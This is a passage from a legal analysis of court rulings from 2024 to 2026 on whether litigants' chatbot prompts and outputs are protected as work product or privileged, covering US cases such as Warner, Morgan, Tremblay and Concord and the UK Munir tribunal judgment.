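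A defendant normally can't appeal until he is sentenced, so the Second Circuit may not see the case for some time. Even then, it would not have to review the privilege ruling, because it can uphold a conviction if a mistake about evidence made no difference to the verdict. For now, other trial judges may follow the opinion or disagree with it, as Rakoff disagreed with *Shih*.

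## Warner v. Gilbarco and later rulings: preparing a lawsuit with a chatbot

On 10 February 2026, the day Judge Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench, a magistrate judge in Detroit reached almost the opposite result. The case was *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and Vontier Corporation for employment discrimination. After her lawyers withdrew, she represented herself and used ChatGPT to help write her filings. The companies demanded "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit.

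Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti heard the dispute and signed the order. Gershwin Drain, the district judge in charge of the case, had referred the dispute to him. Some accounts wrongly credit the ruling to Drain.

### Patti's reasons

The companies filed their request on 23 December 2025, 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence, and Patti denied it for being late. He added that it would have failed anyway because it sought work product and because the information was irrelevant, or at best marginal and out of proportion to the needs of the case. He wrote that the companies' lawyer had spent an "inordinate amount" of Warner's deposition on the subject and that this preoccupation "needs to abate".

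Patti wrote that even if the rules had allowed the request, Warner could claim work-product protection without a lawyer. The companies argued that she had waived it by using ChatGPT. Patti applied much the same test as the D.C. Circuit in *Deloitte*, under which a party waives the protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere in the background.

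These are two separate arguments. Under the adversary test it does not matter whether ChatGPT is a person, because showing her notes to a person with no link to the companies would not have waived protection either. The remark about tools is closer to McCormack and Klapper's objection to *Heppner*, and it would protect attorney-client privilege too. Patti did not need this broader claim and made it in one sentence. The same reply applies to it, that a company runs the tool. Calling the program a tool would not much help someone who used ChatGPT to prepare a lawsuit against OpenAI, because he would be storing his strategy with his adversary.

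Patti also agreed with Warner's warning that the companies' theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* attributes these words to the judge, but he was quoting Warner's brief. The warning, like the precedent of email and cloud storage, is a good argument against the rule the companies wanted, but a weaker one against a narrower rule based on what the provider may do with the text. The companies had no case to cite for either rule, only a Law360 article containing rhetorical questions. A week later they could have quoted Rakoff's footnote, though it concerned privilege, not work product.

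In the same order, Patti refused Warner's demand for two internal reports on the company's investigations, one by its compliance counsel and the other by a compliance investigator. He read both in private, along with declarations supporting the company's claims of protection, and found that the company had produced them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. Warner wanted at least the factual accounts. Patti replied that she had the names of everyone the lawyers interviewed and could have questioned them under oath, but had not. He concluded that each side was trying to get at the other's thinking, and he declined to order either to reveal it.

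### Retention and training

One objection to the ruling is that Patti wrote nothing about OpenAI's terms, although Anthropic's terms were important to the decision in *Heppner*. He did not ask whether Warner had a free account, whether she had opted out of training, or how long OpenAI kept her chats.

Berman's (2025) *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* describes an October 2025 ruling in the same case that barred the parties from uploading documents marked confidential to any AI platform. Berman infers that the court feared the documents would lose their confidentiality. When the companies later complained about ChatGPT, Patti confirmed that they had no evidence that Warner had uploaded any such document. He had thus already forbidden the parties to upload the companies' secrets, but he did not treat Warner's typing in her own thoughts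 as a waiver. These positions are consistent because Warner had promised to protect the companies' documents from everyone, but could waive protection for her own notes only by exposing them to the companies.

Retention or training would matter only if it made the companies likely to see Warner's chats. The companies could subpoena OpenAI for stored chats, but Warner could respond with the same claim of protection, as Dow did when the government sought documents from its auditor. The chance that a trained model would repeat her strategy to the companies' lawyers is tiny. A provider's right to hand over data voluntarily is a bigger problem. Under *Deloitte*, the strength of the provider's promise of confidentiality matters, and a judge cannot assess that without reading the terms. The objection is sound on this point, but it shows a gap in Patti's reasoning more than a wrong result, since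 nothing suggested that OpenAI was about to volunteer Warner's chats to Gilbarco.

### Morgan v. V2X and the name of the tool

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, decided on 30 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado directly addressed storage and training. Archie Morgan, also self-represented, was suing V2X for discrimination and retaliation. V2X suspected that he had put its confidential documents into an AI tool and wanted to know which one. He answered that his choice of software was work product, and complained that V2X's lawyers had their own AI systems while trying to restrict his.

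Braswell began with the text and history of Rule 26. Before 1970, some courts protected only lawyers' work, and the drafters amended the rule that year to end the practice. Since then, judges have protected self-represented litigants' diaries and notebooks. She wrote that requiring a lawyer's involvement for AI material would have no basis in the text and would further disadvantage people without lawyers.

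She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, so Rule 26 did not apply, and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate.

Braswell accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training and other purposes, but held that this does not automatically waive protection. Like the critics of *Heppner*, she compared chatbots to webmail. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, because companies design them to seem empathetic and to draw out sensitive information. This argument is odd, because encouraging people to confide in a product may explain why they do so, but does not make the product more confidential. The argument would also give the best claim to the people most easily persuaded to confide. Her ruling did not depend on it, because she also applied the adversary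 test and found it "highly unlikely" that an opponent would get the chats without legal process.

Morgan still had to name his tool, because he had the burden of showing how the name would reveal his thinking and had only asserted that it would. Braswell did not decide whether a choice of tool could ever reveal strategy. V2X had a legitimate reason to ask, since Morgan appeared to have already uploaded its confidential documents. Braswell's order covered only the platforms he had used with those documents, and she also amended the protective order to keep such material out of most consumer AI tools.

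The two rulings differ on how strongly the law protects a litigant's own thoughts. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reads *Warner* as giving those thoughts the heightened protection for opinion work product, but that language, too, comes from Warner's brief. Braswell read the rule as reserving the heightened protection for a party's attorney or other representative, so a party's own impressions get only ordinary protection. Her reading fits the rule's text better, and it means an opponent who shows substantial need might obtain some of a self-represented litigant's chats.

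*Tym v. Cerno*, decided in New Mexico on 22 April, followed *Morgan*. According to Charlotin's database, the defendants had asked whether a self-represented plaintiff's prompts to tools such as ChatGPT and Claude were work product. The court adopted Braswell's reasoning and held that work-product protection may cover prompts the plaintiff used to prepare filings or prepare for hearings.

### Does a lawyer have to direct the work?

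*Warner*, *Morgan* and *Tym* all involved people without lawyers, so they do not directly contradict *Heppner*, where the defendant had lawyers who had not told him to use Claude. The harder case is a civil litigant who has a lawyer and uses a chatbot without asking the lawyer. Courts that have since decided such cases disagree.

On 3 June 2026, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court protected the ChatGPT conversations of one of the plaintiff's principals, who was not a lawyer (National Law Review, *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, 2026). A company can't normally appear in court without a lawyer, so this case is closer to the university's position than *Warner* is. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes both this ruling and a New York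 ruling from the following day as breaks with *Heppner*.

The protection in *Tate* was partial. As Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains, Dorfman read the chats in private and ordered the plaintiff to produce some pages that were not work product. The plaintiff also had to disclose which materials from the lawsuit it had shared with ChatGPT, including any that the protective order covered.

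The New York ruling, *Assini v. Hayward*, is a less direct challenge to *Heppner* because the litigant, Recchio, was representing himself. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) reports that Recchio's opponents subpoenaed third parties for his prompts, uploads and outputs. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, Justice Fischer relied on *Morgan* and agreed with Recchio that the work-product rules covered his exchanges with AI tools. Braswell had said that an opponent was unlikely to see such chats without legal process, and *Assini* shows that a litigant can block that process too.

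A Massachusetts trial judge, Squires-Lee, reached the opposite result. The plaintiff was disputing whether he had defaulted on a $2 million promissory note. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Work product privilege doesn't protect AI docs created by girlfriend* (2026), he emailed his girlfriend the loan documents and a letter claiming default, and she ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft reply and other documents. His lawyer was not involved. The judge found no work-product protection, siding with *Heppner* and distinguishing *Morgan*. Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) presents *Shealy*, from the same summer, as another example of how a client's use of AI can defeat the protection.

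The Massachusetts result is hard to reconcile with the wording of the federal rule, although the case was in state court. Rule 26 protects documents prepared "by or for" a party, and the girlfriend prepared hers for the plaintiff because of a dispute that was already under way. If she had drafted the reply by hand, that would seem to satisfy the text. The best argument for the judge's view is Rakoff's, that the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space to prepare. The drafters of the 1970 amendment considered that purpose too narrow, at least for civil cases in federal court.

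### Fontainebleau v. Boteach: proof for each conversation

On 21 October 2026, a magistrate judge in the Southern District of Florida issued the most useful ruling so far for anyone who expects to defend such a claim. The Fontainebleau, a luxury hotel in Miami Beach, is suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation over his allegations of antisemitism. The hotel alleges that, before he made them, Boteach had a verbal altercation with a registered guest after midnight one night in December 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hotel's Defamation Lawsuit Against Rabbi Shmuley Boteach* (2025) quotes the earlier ruling that let the case proceed.

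By October 2026 the parties were gathering evidence on damages, and the hotel wanted Boteach's conversations with AI platforms. He claimed that the work-product doctrine protected all of them. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the order, the magistrate judge accepted that Rule 26 can cover material a party prepares on an outside company's AI platform, even without a lawyer's direction, but refused to protect the conversations as a category. Boteach could claim protection for particular documents if he had evidence that he, or someone acting for him, had prepared each in anticipation of litigation. Courts must examine the purpose and circumstances of particular communications, and the use of AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection".

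The hotel therefore obtained some of the chats, those about the hotel and its personnel. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that it got them because they could help determine punitive damages by showing whether Boteach intended to harm the company. His state of mind was in dispute, whereas nobody was trying to prove what Warner had intended, and the companies seemed mainly curious about how she wrote her briefs. A defendant who asks a chatbot how to answer the hotel's complaint is preparing for litigation, but if he asks it for the most damaging way to describe the hotel in a post, he has created evidence, and the chat is no more protected than a text message to a friend.

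The timing of each chat matters for the same reason. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* gives the example of an employee using ChatGPT to write a discrimination complaint to her human resources department while she still works there. At that point a lawsuit is possible but not necessarily expected, so if she later sues, the employer can probably obtain the document.

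Proving all this is tedious, because a chat may run for weeks and drift from strategy to public relations to personal matters, and the user has to show why each part he wants to withhold was preparation for the lawsuit. But anyone claiming work product has always had to do this. In *Warner*, Gilbarco did it for its two investigation reports, with a privilege log that listed them and declarations that explained why the company had made them. Warner did nothing comparable for her chats, and did not have to, because the companies had asked for everything, too late, without showing that any of it mattered. A litigant whose opponent makes a narrower and better-timed request can expect to be treated as Boteach was.

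### Institutions with lawyers

A university cannot represent itself as Warner did, so it cannot argue that party and advocate are the same person. It can rely on the wording of Rule 26, which covers work by a party's agents, including its staff. Suppose an assistant in the board office gives ChatGPT the lawyer's memo on the contractor's lawsuit and asks for a summary to help the board decide on a settlement. In a court that follows *Tate* or *Fontainebleau*, the summary has a decent chance of protection even though no lawyer asked for it, and the upload is unlikely to waive the memo's own protection. In a court that reasons like the Massachusetts judge, the summary could be unprotected because the assistant acted apart from counsel.

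A lawyer's written instruction would remove most of that risk. According to another National Law Review article on *Warner* and *Heppner*, the case that "matters most" is a represented party's use of an enterprise AI tool at counsel's direction, which was still unresolved. Work-product protection ought to be easy to establish there, since such use meets even Rakoff's test and the provider has promised confidentiality. The university's difficulties are more likely to come from what staff do on their own.

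Institutions also produce far more records than individuals do, many of them unrelated to lawsuits. Patti protected Gilbarco's reports because the company had made them for litigation. If the board office summarises every closed session for trustees who missed it, the summary of the meeting about the contractor is a routine record, and the university would have to show that it made that one because of the lawsuit. The law also attributes a state of mind to the university, and opponents may want to prove it. If a manager had asked a chatbot how to delay the contractor's payments without seeming to breach the contract, the contractor would have the same argument for those chats as the Fontainebleau had for Boteach's.

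Outside experts create a further risk, which the rulings about self-represented litigants don't address. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Judge Vernon Oliver of the federal court in Connecticut upheld an order against the Conservation Law Foundation in its lawsuit over a New Haven fuel terminal. The foundation's expert witness, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had used "AI as a sieve" to find relevant documents, and her research assistant ran the searches with an OpenAI model in a dedicated Microsoft cloud environment. Oliver held that the prompts her team used to choose which documents she read were part of the basis for her opinions, which Rule 26 requires a testifying expert to disclose. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, although it had told its opponent that it kept no record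 of experimental prompts.

A confidential cloud contract did not help there because waiver was not in dispute. An expert who testifies must show how she reached her conclusions. If the university hires an accountant to testify about what the contractor is owed, and the accountant uses an AI tool to pick out the relevant invoices, the contractor can ask for the prompts.

### Why none of this settles attorney-client privilege

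Warner, who had no lawyer, had objected on grounds of attorney-client privilege as well as work product, but, as McGuireWoods point out, Patti did not address the privilege. A court in the same Michigan district did so in April 2026, in *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, which Charlotin also lists. The plaintiff, who was also representing herself, consulted ChatGPT while answering questions at her deposition. When the airline's lawyer asked whether she was typing the questions into it, she refused to answer and claimed attorney-client privilege. The court rejected the claim because she had no attorney, and ordered her to answer without AI.

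Patti's ruling on waiver does not extend to privilege either. His main point, that OpenAI was not Warner's adversary, does not help a privilege claim, and the Michigan order itself quotes the stricter rule for privilege. His remark about tools and persons would help more, but he did not apply it to privilege.

Braswell's discussion of confidentiality is more promising for the university. She thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from a chatbot even though the provider stores data and trains on it. This contradicts Rakoff's conclusion about Anthropic's terms, so the university can quote her if the contractor quotes him. The contractor will point out that she did not need the passage to decide the case, and that she wrote in the same Colorado order that mainstream tools "persistently collect and store data and could compromise confidentiality". She was explaining why V2X's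 documents should be kept out of those tools, but a lawyer's memo is at least as sensitive.

The university may not need to win that argument for the memo on the contractor's lawsuit, because the memo is also work product and its advice on the strength of the claim is opinion work product. The university would need to win it if the assistant had instead uploaded a lawyer's advice on a change to the tenure rules when no lawsuit was expected.

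## Tremblay v. OpenAI: lawyers' prompts and the cost of relying on the results

Heppner, Warner and Boteach all used chatbots without a lawyer's involvement. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California, the lawyers wrote the prompts themselves, so it is the closest case to a university's legal office using AI.

A group of authors allege that OpenAI copied their books to train ChatGPT. As Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock explain on the law firm Duane Morris's blog, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT summarises the books so accurately that it must retain knowledge of them. Their lawyers asked ChatGPT about the books before suing and attached some of the prompts and answers to the complaint.

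OpenAI wanted the rest, including the account settings the lawyers had used and the tests that did not give the authors' "preferred, cherry-picked" results. The request was reasonable, because if the lawyers got one good summary in fifty attempts, the exhibit would prove much less than it seemed to.

### Two judges disagree about the failed tests

Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand over the material on 24 June 2024, as eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced Court Rules* (2024) reports. He classed the settings and failed tests as fact work product, meaning information gathered for a lawsuit that does not reveal a lawyer's thinking, and held that the authors had waived its protection by using the successful tests. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), Illman answered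 that nobody could replicate the authors' tests without the exact settings and prompts.

District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him on 8 August 2024. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because the lawyers had written them and they showed the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate" ChatGPT, as quoted in Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026). An opponent can get such material only by showing that the lawyer's thinking is directly at issue and that the need for it is compelling. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) reports that she found no such showing. She also rejected subject-matter waiver, so the plaintiffs gave up protection only for the results in their complaint.

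Her reasoning is more convincing for the prompts, which show what a lawyer thought worth asking, than for the account settings, which reveal very little about the lawyer's legal theory. The failed answers are harder to classify because each is a fact about ChatGPT but usually reveals the question.

Illman's point about replication is true, but OpenAI did not obviously need to repeat the authors' tests. It could ask its own product to summarise the same books a thousand times and count how often the summary was accurate. The authors' failed tests matter more if they want to prove something about their own investigation, such as how easily they got their results. This happened in the next case.

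### At-issue waiver

A party usually waives work-product protection by letting an adversary see the material. At-issue waiver, which courts often describe as using a protection as both a sword and a shield, happens when a party uses protected material to prove a point and then withholds the parts its opponent needs to test that proof.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limited this kind of waiver in *United States v. Sanmina* (2020). Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer, supported a tax deduction with an outside firm's valuation report, which cited two memos by Sanmina's in-house lawyers. The tax authorities asked for the memos. The court held that Sanmina had waived work-product protection by relying on the report, but only for the factual parts of the memos. It said a waiver must be "closely tailored" to the opponent's needs and go only as far as necessary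 to remove an unfair advantage.

### Concord v. Anthropic: the waiver grows with the evidence

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen applied *Sanmina* in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the same California court as *Tremblay*. Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. They and their agents had prompted Claude to produce lyrics, and Anthropic asked to see every attempt. Van Keulen ruled on versions of this request several times that year.

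On 23 May Van Keulen refused Anthropic's request. The publishers had already produced the 4,659 prompts and outputs they relied on. She agreed with *Tremblay* that the others were work product and found "at least a limited waiver", but thought the request went too far whether the material was fact or opinion work product. Anthropic argued that it needed the failed prompts to rebut the claim that Claude readily produced lyrics. Van Keulen replied that the publishers had so far cited their results only as examples of infringement, and that nobody yet knew what evidence they would use to prove ease of use. She left Anthropic free to ask again about specific contentions. National Law Review's *AI, eDiscovery, and Privilege* (2026) says that she found a waiver through witness testimony in this order, but she made that finding seven months later.

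It was clearer by October that the publishers intended to show that Claude's guardrails, the filters meant to stop it from reproducing lyrics, had failed for their investigators. Magistrate Judge van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver", according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). The publishers had to state how many of their own prompts appeared in a random sample of five million Claude exchanges, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many failed, but they did not have to hand over the prompts. In November she ordered the same counts for a second set of about 15,000 exchanges. She also barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about the numbers in depositions, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports.

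The publishers then said their investigator and some of their own people would testify that they had got lyrics out of Claude with prompts that "anyone could do". On 18 December van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, that those witnesses and investigators had submitted after the lawsuit began. She reasoned that Anthropic could not cross-examine them effectively without seeing the failed attempts, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). She also ordered fuller statistics on the publishers' tests, because a party that tells the court how many of its tests succeeded must also tell its opponent how many it ran.

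Even then she kept the waiver narrow. The pre-suit prompts stayed protected because the publishers meant to use that investigation mainly to show ease of use and wilfulness, and statistics were enough to test those claims. So did prompts that lawyers wrote and kept to themselves. But prompts that lawyers drafted and then gave to investigators or witnesses to use lost their protection, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025).

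*Concord* is odd in light of *Deloitte* because the publishers had put their work product into their adversary's hands. The five million exchanges came from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic lacked only a way to tell which prompts were the publishers', so it had asked for their investigators' email addresses and usernames. Van Keulen's May order does not consider whether typing a prompt into the defendant's product is itself a disclosure to an adversary. Perhaps it should not count, since nobody can test a product without using it. If protection can survive use of an adversary's product, it should easily survive storage on a neutral provider's servers. Still, because the order did not address the point, *Concord* is weak authority for a legal office defending a summary it made on its opponent's system.

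### An expert's prompts

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, the Connecticut case about Naomi Oreskes's prompts, Judge Vernon Oliver relied on a testifying expert's duty to disclose, not on waiver. Kelly Twigger's Minerva26 article on the ruling dates the order (docket no. 1032) to 20 November 2026.

Oliver affirmed an order that Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish had made in May on the different ground that an expert's methodology is open to discovery. According to the law firm Dechert, the foundation's objections included that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery, that the parties had agreed to exempt "expert notes", and that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts. Farrish rejected the last objection because Oreskes's assistant had called them prompts in a sworn declaration. He also told the foundation that if a diligent search found nothing more, it must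 say so in a signed response, and that he could impose sanctions if the response later proved untrue (eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) quotes the order).

The foundation also argued that the prompts had only narrowed down a large set of documents and that Oreskes had never considered the prompts in forming her opinions, according to Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) took a similar view in June, before Oliver ruled. It compared the prompts to keyword searches or conversations with a research assistant and called the precedent for disclosing them "thin".

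The comparison with a research assistant does not help the foundation much. If an assistant had read the files and picked out a few hundred, the other side would have asked Oreskes how he chose them, since a poor selection could have left out documents that contradicted her. A keyword search is easy to repeat, but the result of a prompt depends on its exact wording and on the model, so without the prompt nobody can check what the search missed.

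The parties' agreement about expert notes supported a better argument, but they had made it by email in August 2024 and it did not mention AI. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) advises lawyers to address AI in such agreements before a dispute starts, because an agreement that omits it leaves them unprotected.

### One digest, four readers

Suppose the university's legal office puts the contractor's 400 invoices into an enterprise AI tool, with a prompt asking for the kinds of error that would best support a defence. The tool returns a two-page digest listing 60 faulty invoices and the weak points in the university's position. Making the digest creates little risk of waiver, and most of the risk arises later, when the university uses it to persuade someone.

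If the digest stays in the legal office, *Tremblay* protects it well. The lawyer chose what to look for, so the prompt reveals strategy in a way that "summarise these" would not. The contractor would have to show a compelling need. The invoices themselves are not protected.

Quoting the digest in a confidential report to the governing board should not change this, because the board acts for the client and no adversary has seen the report. The university would lose protection for the quoted passage if somebody published the report with the agenda, but at-issue waiver is the more interesting danger. If the contractor accuses the university of withholding payment in bad faith, the university may want to reply that the trustees relied on a review that found 60 faulty invoices. The contractor can then ask how many invoices the tool read, what the lawyer asked it, and whether an earlier attempt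 found only 12. If the university relies only on numbers, a judge who follows *Concord* might order it to produce only the numbers. If a finance officer testifies that she ran the lawyer's prompts herself and that anyone could have done the same, the university should expect to produce the prompts.

Giving the digest to an accountant who will testify is riskier. Rule 26 protects most communications between lawyers and testifying experts, but not facts or data that the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, or assumptions the expert relied on, so the contractor could probably learn about the 60 invoices. It is unsettled whether he could also get the lawyer's prompts. Oliver's reasoning arguably covers them if the digest determined which invoices the accountant saw. But lawyers have always picked documents for their experts without having to explain every choice, and *Concord* protected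 prompts that only lawyers had used. The university can avoid the problem by sending the accountant all 400 invoices without the digest. Rule 26 gives much stronger protection for work with an accountant who advises but will not testify.

In *Sanmina*, the company lost attorney-client privilege in its lawyers' memos merely by giving them to the firm that prepared the valuation, because it wanted a valuation from that firm, not legal advice. Giving the firm the memos did not waive work-product protection. The university could lose attorney-client privilege in any legal advice the digest contains by showing the digest to an accountant, unless the accountant is helping the lawyers to advise, as in *Kovel*.

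A regulator is usually the riskiest recipient of the digest. If a state auditor is investigating the late payments and the university sends the digest to show that it had good reasons, the university has both disclosed the digest to a potential adversary and relied on it. The waiver may help the contractor as well as the auditor. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave its papers to defence auditors, and the tax authorities then succeeded in obtaining them. The university would do better to send the auditor the invoices and a new explanation of what is wrong with each.

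### Keeping the failures

An institution that might rely on an AI digest has to keep a record of how it made the digest. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'*, advise companies to decide at the start whether they will use AI testing as evidence, and not to build a case around the testing unless they can show that their record of it is complete.

This advice conflicts with the usual advice on confidentiality, which is to pick a provider that deletes everything quickly. An office with a zero data retention agreement can follow both by saving its own copy of each prompt and answer, including failed attempts. If the university cites the 60 faulty invoices in court but has kept only the run that found them, it will have no good answer when the contractor asks how many runs there were.

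## Munir v. Home Secretary: a UK tribunal on uploading client letters

The best-known British statement on AI and privilege comes from the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a disciplinary judgment about two immigration lawyers who cited court decisions that did not exist. The three judges remarked in passing that uploading client letters to a tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives privilege, and that tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoid the problem. Nobody in the case had asked for any documents, whereas in the American cases one side wanted to obtain or use the other's AI material and a judge had to decide whether the law protected it.

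Lawyers usually call the case *Munir*, after Fiza Munir, the applicant in the second of two cases that the judges decided together. ("UK" in the official title stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country.) Commentators disagree about its date. The judges held hearings on 15 October and 5 November 2025 and issued their judgment on 17 November. Peter Lee, a solicitor, notes in the Law Gazette that it was published only on 19 February 2026, which explains the year in the citation. Neither court could have drawn on the other, because the judges wrote three months before Judge Rakoff ruled in *Heppner*, but their judgment became public just after his opinion.

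### How the remarks arose

English courts and tribunals can call lawyers to account for how they conduct cases, a power known as the *Hamid* jurisdiction after a 2012 High Court case. The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber had seen a considerable increase in invented authorities in late 2025 and was trying to stop it.

In the first case, Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers had relied on a Court of Appeal decision called *Horleston*. No such decision exists, and the citation belongs to a dispute about equal pay for female support staff. He first told the tribunal that nobody had used AI to draft the appeal, although his firm occasionally used it for administrative tasks such as summarising decision letters. At the hearing, his best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the judges asked about ChatGPT, he said he had pasted in his draft emails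 explaining Home Office decisions to clients, to improve the wording, and had uploaded the decision letters to get summaries for clients. He now realised that this was a data breach and promised to tell the clients and his regulators.

The second case involved no uploads, as far as the judgment shows. Munir's solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, had filed grounds drafted by his brother that contained false citations, and the judges referred Rasheed to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The privilege point is known by Munir's name, although it did not arise from his papers.

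The remarks come at the end of the discussion of Mohammed, in a paragraph that begins "We also observe". The judges repeated the warning in broader and stronger terms in their conclusions and in the headnote, the official summary at the top of the judgment. "Client letters and decision letters" became "confidential documents", and advice to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, became a statement that such conduct should be referred to the Commissioner "in any event". The sentence about Copilot appears only in the original paragraph, so the headnote gives the warning without the exception.

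### Whether the remarks bind anyone

The tribunal's remarks on privilege do not bind other courts, because the judges could decide whether to refer two lawyers to their regulators without taking a view on privilege. The judgment lists a barrister for Mohammed, and Rasheed appearing for himself, but no advocate for the Home Office. Fields objects that nobody argued the point or gave evidence about how the technology works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in a note on Mondaq, says more cautiously that it is unclear what submissions the judges heard. The High Court need not follow the Upper Tribunal in any case, though the tribunal's decisions are highly persuasive, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026). This decision is less persuasive on privilege because the judges gave only one sentence of reasons.

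That sentence also fails to distinguish between the two sorts of document Mohammed had uploaded, only one of which was probably privileged. His emails explained a decision to a client, which looks like legal advice. The decision letters came from the Home Office, the client's opponent, so they were not communications between lawyer and client and had no privilege to waive. They can still be highly confidential, particularly in an asylum case, and uploading them may well have breached his duties to his clients and data-protection law. A court deciding a real privilege dispute would have to consider the two separately.

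### What the judges meant by "open source"

The judges called ChatGPT an "open source" tool and Copilot a "closed source" one. Lee explains that makers of open-source software publish its code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, modify and reuse it. ChatGPT does not fit that definition. *Pasting away privilege* (2026), by the law firm Spencer West, describes such tools as proprietary services that a company hosts, which is also true of Copilot.

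The judges evidently meant "consumer" and "enterprise", but the mistake could mislead a careful reader. A law firm can run a model with a genuinely open licence on a computer in its own office, so that the client's letter never leaves the building, yet this would count as the dangerous option under the tribunal's labels.

A product's name does not settle the matter either. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that many providers sell enterprise versions of their public tools, and that the data terms can differ significantly. ChatGPT has business versions, and Copilot has a free consumer version. The judges may have been thinking of the Copilot version they use themselves, since in April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) had introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat, available on judges' devices, as a "private AI tool".

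### Is an upload in the public domain?

Taken literally, the first claim is wrong. Information is in the public domain when anyone who looks can find it, and neither the public nor the Home Office could have looked up what Mohammed typed into ChatGPT. Disclosure to one company is not publication, but a consumer provider does have a copy, which it may keep and use for training. Fields warns against taking comfort from the argument that one document is lost among the billions used in training. He accepts that as a fair description of training, but says the disclosure that matters happens at upload, when the material leaves the lawyer's control on someone else's terms. He is right, and this also means that deleting the chat later does not undo the disclosure.

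Guidance issued to judges a few weeks earlier may have influenced the tribunal. The cover of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is dated 8 October 2025, though the copy reproduced by the immigration-law site EIN is dated 31 October. It tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world" because, it says, public chatbots retain everything users enter and can use it to answer other users.

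That is a poor description of consumer chatbots, which do not normally consult one customer's conversations to answer another's question. There is a small remaining risk that a model later trained on a client's letter will repeat it. The same guidance advises judges to turn off chat history, which should prevent training and lead to deletion after 30 days, but still tells them to assume disclosure.

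The guidance is a sensible precaution, since a judge deciding whether to paste in a draft ruling loses little by assuming that doing so would publish it. But the tribunal wrote that an upload *is* publication, so a client loses a legal right. The tribunal's wording is close to the guidance's, but the judgment does not cite the guidance, so any connection is a guess.

### Sharing a document in confidence

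Privilege can be lost without publication, so the tribunal's result may be right even though its reasoning was bad. English law has two forms of privilege, and both depend on confidentiality, according to Osborne Clarke. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. Litigation privilege covers confidential communications with third parties if their dominant purpose is to get advice, information or evidence for litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect.

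An English client is worse off than an American one in this respect. Warner kept work-product protection because OpenAI was not her adversary, whatever its terms allowed. If the university facing the contractor's lawsuit were in England and its assistant had pasted the lawyer's memo into a consumer tool, the university would probably have to show that the memo was still confidential, whichever form of privilege it claimed.

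English law is more generous about what counts as confidential. A client can show a privileged document to someone in confidence for a particular purpose and still withhold it from everyone else, which lawyers call limited waiver. Spencer West says the courts have accepted disclosure to translators, copying bureaus and cloud storage companies that owe a duty of confidence. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have had a better argument in England if it had given its papers to the defence auditors in confidence and only for the audit. A document loses its confidentiality entirely, however, if it is printed in a newspaper.

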